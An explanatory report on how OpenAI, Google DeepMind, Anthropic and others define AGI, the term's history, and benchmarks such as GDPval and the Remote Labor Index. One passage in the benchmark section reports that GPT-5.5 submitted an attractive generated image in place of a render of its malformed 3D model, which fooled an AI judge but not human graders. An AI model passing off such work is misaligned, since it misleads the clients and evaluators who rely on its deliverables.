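# How frontier AI companies define AGI, when they expect it and what they are spending on it

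## What AGI is and which companies say they are building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, defines it in roughly this way in its short briefing *AGI* and warns that definitions vary. Several of the largest AI companies say their purpose is to build AGI, or something close to it under another name. The term, which is older than all of these companies, first appeared in a paper about arms races, and a few years later a researcher proposed it again as a book title.

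### Some vocabulary

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one job or a small family of jobs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could do nothing else. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also classes AlphaFold as narrow, although this Google DeepMind program predicts the structure of proteins better than any human scientist. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was a student when Kasparov lost. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled that Kasparov had impressed him more than the machine had, because Kasparov could also speak five languages and drive a car. The difference between narrow and general AI is a matter of degree. DQN, an early DeepMind program, learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, which made it much broader than a chess program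 but still far from general.

Most current attempts to build general AI use large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on LLMs. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers invented in 2017. Developers have improved LLMs with better algorithms and by scaling, which means training with more computing power ("compute"), data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Some researchers think a few more years of scaling will produce AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

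An agent is an AI system, now usually an LLM, that uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. The model picks an action, such as running code or opening a web page, and ordinary software performs it and returns the result so the model can pick the next action. Agents matter here because most paid work consists of projects rather than single answers. For its own purposes, METR counts a system as AGI only if it can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even when a complicated project lasts for months. By that definition, a chatbot that answered every exam question correctly could still fall well short of AGI.

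### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about war. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argued that self-replicating molecular factories and advanced AI could each set off an arms race that no major power would dare to stay out of. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge, and usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in such tasks. OpenAI's later definition is similarly practical. Gubrud thought these systems might appear within the first few decades of this century. He also expected that a machine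 that only reproduced human intelligence would probably exceed it, because it would never tire and its owners could copy it instead of educating each new one for twenty years.

Others then arrived at the phrase independently. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and had no title they liked. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that the name lacked pizazz, but that his working title, "Real AI", was too provocative because narrow AI is real too.

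The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the term "strong AI", but it implied that every existing system was "weak", and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "Artificial general intelligence" at least echoed the g factor, the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what intelligence is. He says the book came out in 2005, though others date it to 2007. He heard of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

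### How it became a company goal

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, as Hassabis recounted in a post by DeepMind (2019). The plan they showed investors was first to solve intelligence, then to use it to solve everything else. "By solve intelligence, we meant build AGI," Hassabis said at Stanford in 2026. He gave that explanation sixteen years later, but he was already using the term in public in 2010. A profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him hesitating onstage that August before telling the audience that he would talk about ways to build AGI.

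Google later bought DeepMind, and in 2023 merged it with the Google Brain team. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) reminded staff that in 2010 many people thought general AI was far-fetched and decades away. He expected AI, "and ultimately AGI", to drive one of the greatest transformations in history. Google DeepMind's website still includes this prediction in nearly the same words.

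OpenAI first described its goal in different terms. In December 2015 it announced itself as a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). The founders also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good or damage "human-level AI" might do, in a passage that Converge Digest's *OpenAI Sets Out to Guide Artificial Intelligence Development* (2015) quoted. One phrase in the announcement seems to have changed since. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) quoted the founders' belief that AI should be as evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's current copy has only "as possible".

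OpenAI officially adopted the term AGI in its Charter of April 2018, which defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

Later companies have used more varied wording. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its mission statement refers to "transformative AI", a term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system at or above Nobel-laureate level in most fields that can work alone for long periods. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the universe. METR still counts xAI among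 the companies that have said they intend to build AGI, citing a news report in which Musk predicted "full AGI" by 2029, though that is a prediction rather than a statement of purpose. METR also includes DeepSeek, a Chinese lab founded in 2023, citing the company's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence. By July 2025 he was calling the goal "personal superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, had already cofounded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, set up a superintelligence team there in November 2025. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, named AGI as the main objective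 of its AI work in February 2025. By that September he was describing superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI.

| Company | Year | Stated goal | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | "Solve intelligence", then use it on everything else | AGI |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit | Human-level AI |
| OpenAI | 2018 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | AGI |
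| Anthropic | 2021 (founded) | A safe transition through transformative AI | Powerful AI |
| xAI | 2023 | Understand the universe | AGI, in Musk's forecasts |
| DeepSeek | 2023 (founded) | Pursue AGI | AGI |
| Meta | 2024 | Build general intelligence | AGI |
| Meta | 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" for its users | Superintelligence |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Build a safe superintelligence | Superintelligence |
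| Microsoft AI | 2025 | Superintelligence that serves people | Superintelligence |
| Alibaba | 2025 | AGI first, then superintelligence | Both |

### Moving away from the word

By 2025, several companies had a goal beyond AGI. Mind Matters, a news site skeptical of claims about AI, quoted an October 2025 magazine article that mocked superintelligence as the new flavor, brought in because talk of AGI had become commonplace. The criticism is partly fair, but the idea is not new. In 1997, Gubrud already expected machines to pass straight through the human level. A company with this further goal can treat AGI as a stage on the way and need not say exactly when it has passed it.

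OpenAI still uses the term "AGI", but less often. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) opens with what AI in general could do for society and a warning that a small group might come to hold the power it brings. OpenAI's Charter uses "AGI" twelve times. Kashmir Reader counted two uses in the new statement and concluded that OpenAI had downgraded AGI as a goal.

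A word count is weak evidence for that, and Euronews (2026) found the mission of benefiting all of humanity in both documents. However, its comparison does show a change in how OpenAI describes AI progress. In 2018 OpenAI wrote about one threshold and how to behave on the way to it. The 2026 text describes society adapting to "each successive level of AI capability", with no single level that changes everything.

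Newer terms are not obviously clearer than older ones such as strong AI, AGI and transformative AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, notes that people often use recent labels such as "frontier AI" and "foundation model" interchangeably.

### Definitions, forecasts, targets and claims of arrival

Company leaders make several kinds of statement about AGI, and they often switch between them in a single interview. A definition specifies what would count as AGI. It has no date and cannot turn out false, although it can be vague or convenient for the company that wrote it. A forecast, such as Musk's forecast of 2029, is a belief about when something that meets the definition will exist, whoever builds it.

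A target is a date by which a company intends to have built something itself. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher, a system that does AI research without people directing each step, by March 2028. OpenAI could meet that target without having built AGI as its Charter defines it, and another company could build AGI even if OpenAI missed the target. A claim of arrival is an assertion that an existing system already meets the definition of AGI. Anyone with access to the system can test that claim today, if the definition is precise enough.

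A mission statement about AGI commits a company to a goal without setting a date, so it is weak evidence that the company expects AGI soon.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires a definition of AGI, and a stricter definition would make the same project less likely to meet the condition.

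Some remarks are compatible with almost any AGI timeline. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that in ten years' time people would realize that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now". The singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress accelerates beyond anyone's ability to foresee the results. His remark mentions ten years and sounds like a claim that something has begun, but it gives no date for AGI and no test for it.

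The most damaging shift in meaning is probably the one between definitions of AGI, because it is easy to miss. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus" in which the word is so familiar that people assume they agree on what it refers to and what the research is for. The paper argues that researchers should give up AGI as a guiding goal, partly because definitions like OpenAI's reduce complicated social and scientific questions to economic value. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the complaint about the word. Among the definitions METR lists, one requires $100 billion in profits and another requires world GDP to grow at 10% a year. Both depend on customers, prices and regulation as well as on what the AI can do, so a system might meet either of them years before or after it met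 the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

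## OpenAI's definition, term by term

OpenAI's 2018 Charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company did not attach a test to the definition, a list of occupations, or a group of people to compare a system with. Anyone applying the definition has to supply these, and reasonable choices can give opposite answers for the same system.

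### "Highly autonomous"

A system might count as "highly autonomous" if it can take a complete brief and return finished work without anyone helping. This is easy to test by giving the system the files a worker would get, leaving it alone and grading the result. Holding a job also requires working out what needs doing, asking the right person when instructions are unclear, finding mistakes from weeks ago and keeping several projects going at once. To show that an AI can do this, a company would need records from real workplaces over several months, including how often people stepped in and how much of the work they redid.

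"Autonomous" could also mean that a system sets its own goals. OpenAI probably did not mean this, because the rest of its definition is about work that somebody wants done and will pay for.

Developers can also make a system act less independently than it could. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, that if a user does not answer a question, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where it can but waits for a reply before consequential decisions. Counting those pauses as failures of autonomy would penalize caution. A fair test would distinguish between a system needing help and a system asking for permission because its owner wants it to.

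### "Outperform humans"

Because OpenAI's definition is about economic value, the natural comparison is with the people who do the work now, such as the typical lawyer at law or the typical bookkeeper at bookkeeping. Beating average adults at patent law would mean little, since they would make poor patent lawyers, and beating the country's best patent lawyer is more than most working lawyers could do. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doubts that "human-level" can have a precise meaning, since people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that there is no standard human. That is a fair objection to the idea of human-level intelligence in general, but it has less force within one occupation, where employers routinely compare candidates with their existing staff.

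Many workers now use AI. A system that beats an accountant working without AI may still lose to an accountant who uses the same system, and OpenAI did not specify whether it meant people working with AI or without it.

The word "outperform" needs a measure too. If an AI writes a contract as good as a lawyer's for a hundredth of the price, a reader who didn't know which was which would rate them equal, but a client would prefer the cheaper one. If the AI writes better contracts nineteen times in twenty but on the twentieth invents a clause that ruins the client, its average quality is irrelevant. Good evidence would therefore consist of repeated comparisons with workers of a stated skill level, with quality, cost and serious failures recorded separately. Taken strictly, "outperform" also excludes ties, which makes a surprisingly large difference to the scores below.

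### "Economically valuable work"

OpenAI did not exclude physical work from the Charter definition. Read literally, it covers nursing, cooking and roofing as well as accounting, so a system with no robots to control would be unable to do much of the work in the economy. METR's definition avoids this problem by covering only non-physical work. If OpenAI's definition is read the same way, a system can be tested entirely on computer-based tasks, but testing it against the literal definition would also require trials in places such as hospitals and kitchens.

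Wages are the obvious measure of value, though they leave out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children. They are also prices, which a capable AI would change. If a system did everyone's bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping would soon account for a smaller share of what people earn. Measured by wages, the system would then do a smaller share of "economically valuable" work because it was so good at bookkeeping. The $100 billion profit test has a similar weakness.

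A claim about AGI therefore needs a base year. In 1800 most people in most countries worked on farms. Machines now do much of that work better than people can, but they aren't considered AGI. Using the jobs of 2018, when OpenAI wrote the Charter, keeps the threshold fixed, whereas using current jobs means it moves as people shift toward work that machines do badly.

### "Most"

"Most" usually means more than half, although some readers take it to mean nearly all. Even with the usual meaning, readers have to decide what total the half is measured against.

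Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 40 in desk jobs and 60 in physical jobs, and desk workers earn twice as much. Every job consists of ten tasks that take equal time. An AI beats people at nine of the ten tasks in every desk job but at none in the physical jobs. The economy has 1,000 tasks, 400 of them in desk jobs, and the AI is better at 360. If tasks are weighted by pay, with each physical task worth 1 and each desk task worth 2, the whole economy is worth 1,400 and the AI's tasks are worth 720.

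| Unit | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Desk tasks | 360 of 400 | 90% |
| All tasks | 360 of 1,000 | 36% |
| All tasks by pay | 720 of 1,400 | About 51% |
| Whole jobs | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The AI is the same in every row. It outperforms people at most work if one counts desk tasks or pay, but not if one counts all tasks or whole jobs.

The majority by pay is also fragile, because it depends on desk workers earning more than 1.875 times as much as the others. At 1.8 times, the AI's share drops to 49%, and if desk workers earned the same as physical workers, it would drop to 36%. If the AI learns the tenth desk task, the size of the change depends on the measure. Its share of tasks rises from 36% to 40% and its share of pay from 51% to 57%, but its share of whole jobs rises from zero to 40%, because it can now do every task in a desk job.

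Counting work by pay probably fits "economically valuable" best. Counting whole jobs fits "highly autonomous" better, because the tenth task may be the one in which a person checks and coordinates the other nine. The two phrases in OpenAI's definition therefore support different ways of counting, which lead to different conclusions in this example.

Majumdar makes the general point formally. He writes the claim that a system A is AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is the set of tasks, μ the weight on each task, Π the way of scoring performance and B the resources the system may use. He argues that without μ the claim is neither true nor false. He proves this by taking any system that scores higher on one task than on another and setting the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes if all the weight is on the task it does well and fails if all the weight is on the other. No economist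 would propose weights like these, so the proof shows only that one has to state the weights. The example above is more troubling because it shows that two sensible sets of weights can give different answers.

He also says that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can undo a claim of AGI, but his proof doesn't establish this. In the proof, the weight that moves must exceed the share of failures the definition tolerates. A definition that requires success at more than half of all work tolerates failure at nearly half. A system that succeeds at 51% of the work could lose its majority after a small change in wages, but a system that succeeds at 95% could not.

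### Two attempts to measure it

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test that comes close to its own definition of AGI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*, described the test as an early attempt to find out how near OpenAI's systems were to outperforming people at economically valuable work. A month later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published a test built from freelance jobs (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*).

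| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations | 240 projects, 23 types of work |
| Used for scores | 220 tasks | 230 projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Origin | Professionals wrote tasks based on their jobs | Mostly past work by freelancers |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

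To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it picked the "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total wages. It used the AI model GPT-4o to classify tasks in a government database of occupations as digital or non-digital, and counted an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Up to 40% of an included job may be non-digital, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI could do the whole job.

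Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished piece of work by an expert. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with the human one without being told which is which, and choose a winner or call a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so each score partly reflects their personal preferences.

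The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which adds some credibility to a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself. Graders judged 47.6% of the model's deliverables to be as good as or better than the expert's. The paper reports this figure, then in the next sentence puts the result at "just over half the tasks" without explaining the difference.

By February 2026 the top score had reached 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of such tests for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro earned that score with 60% wins and 14% ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. GPT-5.2 did well on most comparisons if ties count, but if "outperform" means winning, it was exactly at the 50% threshold.

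A win rate also differs from the share of work a model can do. A model that wins 60% of comparisons might win every comparison on 60% of the tasks and none on the rest, or it might win 60% of the comparisons on every task. In the first case, an employer could safely hand over a large set of tasks, but in the second, somebody would have to check everything. The headline score doesn't distinguish between these cases, though OpenAI could in principle do so because it collected nine comparisons per task for each model it tested at launch.

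OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra contain no GDPval score. They list other work tests, including Agents' Last Exam, on which Astra scored 59.3%, and AutomationBench, on which it scored 41.4%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates models, ran Astra on GDPval tasks in September and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for OpenAI's previous model. This is evidence about efficiency, but Artificial Analysis's version of the test cannot show whether Astra outperforms people because, according to Brand and Burnham, its AI judge compares the models' work only with other models' work, not with human work.

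### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects, most of which clients had already bought. Its designers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid them for samples of past projects, each with the original brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

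At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results: 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and, for Anthropic's models, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave the top score as 16.1%, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also lists it as 15.8%.

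Some of the increase comes from giving the AI more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the original agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticized its drafts until they improved. But these changes are unlikely to explain most of the gain, because Opus 4.5 already had more time and upgraded software and still scored under 4%.

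The index can also be used to compare the cost of AI and human work. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Roughly five in six attempts failed, so if every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. Fable 5 probably used less than its limit on many projects, but having someone separate the acceptable results from the failures would have added to the cost.

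That checking is hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had produced a malformed 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, which current AI agents do poorly. For now, any claim that AI outperforms people at this kind of work therefore needs human graders.

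The designers faced the weighting problem too, because the automation rate counts every project equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000. They also defined a "dollars earned" measure, which adds up the prices of the projects an agent completes. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so an agent could complete a fair number of these and still earn only a small part of the $143,991 available.

### Why the scores are so far apart

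GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which is a real example of the weighting problem. The model ran at different effort settings on the two tests, but that hardly explains so large a gap.

Brand and Burnham attribute the low freelance scores partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's general weakness at work with images, sound and video. The Center's later analysis favors the second explanation. Success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased. Current models failed at transcribing music, which takes a skilled person little time, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Researchers often measure AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system can usually complete. That measure assumes that work which takes people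 longer is harder for AI, which was not the case on these projects.

The kind of work seems to matter more. Evaluators must be able to judge a freelance project by looking at it or listening to it, so the index leans toward design and video. GDPval leans toward research and writing, and its outputs are mostly office documents, which language models handle well. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix is closer to the real freelance market, and the average project length matches Upwork's. But freelancing is a small and unusual part of the economy, and neither test represents all paid work well, or even all computer work.

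GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both omit physical labor. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, customer service and other work with direct client contact, along with projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In both tests, the AI gets a clear brief and all the necessary files at the start, and has one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they supplied less context. A third test in Brand and Burnham's comparison, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files to tasks in banking, consulting and law to imitate a messy office. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, though an AI judge graded the answers and there was no human work to compare them with.

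High scores would thus be decent evidence that AI outperforms people on well-specified digital tasks, but little evidence that it could hold a job autonomously. Brand and Burnham expect that even with near-perfect scores, workers would still plan, delegate and check, much as programmers now do with coding agents. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time and money saved by a similar arrangement, in which an expert tries the model first and does the task personally if the result is unsatisfactory. An AI can be very useful in that role without meeting the Charter's definition of AGI.

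### OpenAI's other wordings

In a 2023 essay about its plans, OpenAI repeated its mission but described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition omits autonomy, work and economic value. A system that answered every question better than an expert but could not carry out a project would meet it and fail the Charter's. A collection of specialized systems might meet the Charter's definition but not this one. "Smarter" also seems to exclude roofing, so in the example above the relevant number would be closer to 90% than to 36%. The newer definition is easier to understand but harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of being generally smarter.

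The essay also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If progress is continuous, any threshold for AGI is partly arbitrary, which makes it more important to state exactly where the threshold is.

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale of five levels, which Bloomberg reported and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, examined for Fortune:

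| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hold a conversation, like the chatbots of the time |
| 2 | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Take actions as an agent |
| 4 | Help with invention |
| 5 | Do the work of an entire organization |

Executives reportedly told employees that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. Goldman noticed that AGI does not appear on the scale. It could be level 4, level 5 or a sixth level that OpenAI had not mentioned. She suspected that the vagueness might be deliberate, since announcing AGI would have commercial consequences for the company.

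The levels and the Charter definition can't be converted into each other, because the levels describe kinds of ability and the Charter definition depends on how much of the economy's work a system can do. A level 5 system would surely be autonomous enough for the Charter, but an AI that could run a software company might still be unable to do most paid work. AI systems may also reach the levels out of order. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which sounds like level 4, yet its results on agent work, which is level 3, were uneven. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

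Altman has since become less enthusiastic about the term. In August 2025 he told CNBC that "AGI" was not very useful, partly because people define it differently and partly because the nature of work keeps changing. Both are good objections to the Charter definition, and the second is the base-year problem. OpenAI has still kept the definition, and the 2018 wording was on its website in August 2026, four months after Altman published his new principles.

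## What the other companies mean by AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its ability to do paid work. Google DeepMind compares machines with human minds across both paid and unpaid tasks, and its researchers have proposed several ways to measure this that do not fully agree. Anthropic avoids the term AGI and describes something harder to build. Most other companies have offered only a one-sentence definition or a slogan.

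### Levels of AGI

DeepMind's later papers build on a grid from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews nine definitions of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's Charter, and concludes that a series of stages would be more useful than a single threshold. It takes the idea from the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The grid has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it does that well.

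| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
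| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None in 2023 |

A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues consider Level 2, "Competent AGI", the closest match to most earlier definitions. Physical tasks are optional, but the tasks must include learning new skills, since no developer can prepare a system in advance for everything people might ask of it. A system can qualify through a demonstration, without being on sale or replacing anyone at work.

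The paper does not list the tasks. It says a system would likely have to pass a very high percentage of them, though probably not all, and gives no exact figure. A claim to Level 2 is therefore easier to refute than to confirm. Critics need only find things that people can typically do and the system cannot, while supporters have to keep adding new tasks and show that the system still passes most of them.

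Comparing a system only with skilled people also makes the threshold higher than it sounds. Suppose 30 adults in 1,000 can program. A system that programs better than half of them is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but it is better than 985 of the 1,000 adults, because the other 970 cannot program. A system that wrote some working code but was worse than all 30 programmers would be at the 0th percentile of skilled adults and the 97th percentile of all adults.

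Autonomy has a separate scale. At autonomy level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. People choose the autonomy level when they deploy a system, so an AGI used only as a consultant would still be an AGI. Better systems make more autonomy practical, and Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable at around Level 4 of performance. They also say a general system needs to know when to ask for help, so GPT-6 Astra's pauses before consequential decisions would count in its favor if they came at the right moments.

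The paper places OpenAI's definition at Level 4. That seems too high if "outperform humans" means doing better than the typical worker, though the words "highly autonomous" may have influenced the choice. The paper also expresses doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

### DeepMind's later papers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans for Level 4 systems, which match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That level suits a paper about harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because a safety plan designed for a system with the abilities of an average office worker would be of little use against an exceptional one. The paper leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. Using Level 4 for the safety plan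 does not commit DeepMind to waiting for that level before calling a system AGI.

A year later, another DeepMind team set a much lower bar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as one person, meaning it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with Level 2, but Level 2 refers to the median *skilled* adult. In the programming example, a system would have to beat half of 30 programmers to reach Level 2, but would only have to write some working code to meet the paper's own definition. The discrepancy is odd because Shane Legg is an author of both papers and of the safety paper.

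Genewein and colleagues were not trying to draw a precise line. They think of intelligence as a continuum and take their inspiration from a formal measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the authors, had proposed in 2007. In simplified notation, the score of an agent A is

Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(T)) × V(A, T)

The sum runs over every task T that a computer could in principle present. V is how well the agent is expected to do on the task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most. The formula supplies the weights that OpenAI's definition lacks, but they have nothing to do with what people value. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula also doesn't specify a score at which AGI begins. Genewein and colleagues use the measure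 as background for the idea of a continuum and do not propose running it as a test.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) makes a more practical proposal, which divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

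Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, and an outside party would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same access to tools. The sample would be representative of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The system would then get a percentile for each faculty, and these percentiles would form its "cognitive profile".

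Burnell and colleagues describe some possible profiles without saying which one would be AGI. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many of them. The second profile is a higher standard than average human ability. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but most people would still miss the standard in at least one faculty.

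Nobody can yet draw up a full profile, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, to get more tests built. Even a complete profile would not show how well a system does a particular job, so Burnell and colleagues also recommend tests of real work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

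### Hassabis's tests and Legg's "minimal AGI"

Creativity is not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues thought it might be too hard to isolate and score objectively, so they included related abilities such as flexible thinking instead. Hassabis gives creativity much more importance. In an interview published by Kantrowitz (2025), he described AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and said he had always used the ability to invent scientific hypotheses as a benchmark.

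Hassabis also wanted an AGI to be consistent across cognitive tasks, so one serious weakness could disqualify a system even if its average performance was high. OpenAI's definition allows a system to be very bad at some kinds of work if it outperforms people at most of the rest. Checking for consistency would mean searching deliberately for failures, especially on tasks that people find easy.

His examples of invention were Go and relativity. AI can already play Go at world-champion level, but he asked whether a system could have invented the game, or arrived at relativity with the information Einstein had. Researchers could test the relativity question by training a model only on material from before Einstein's work and seeing what it proposed. They would need enough old text to train a capable model, and they would have to keep out later documents and avoid hinting at the answer in their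 questions. Inventing Go is harder to test, since it is not obvious who would judge whether a new game was as good, or how many years of play they would need first.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis distinguished solving existing problems from thinking of the question or theory in the first place, which he called "the highest level of scientific creativity". By that standard, even a correct proof of a known conjecture is not enough, because people supplied the question. Genewein and colleagues mention one such case, a proposed AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, written in a form that software can check.

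Almost no human would pass the relativity test. Hassabis can reasonably reply that he means the capabilities of the human mind at its best, which have included discoveries like relativity. But *From AGI to ASI* uses the median person as its comparison, which is a very different standard.

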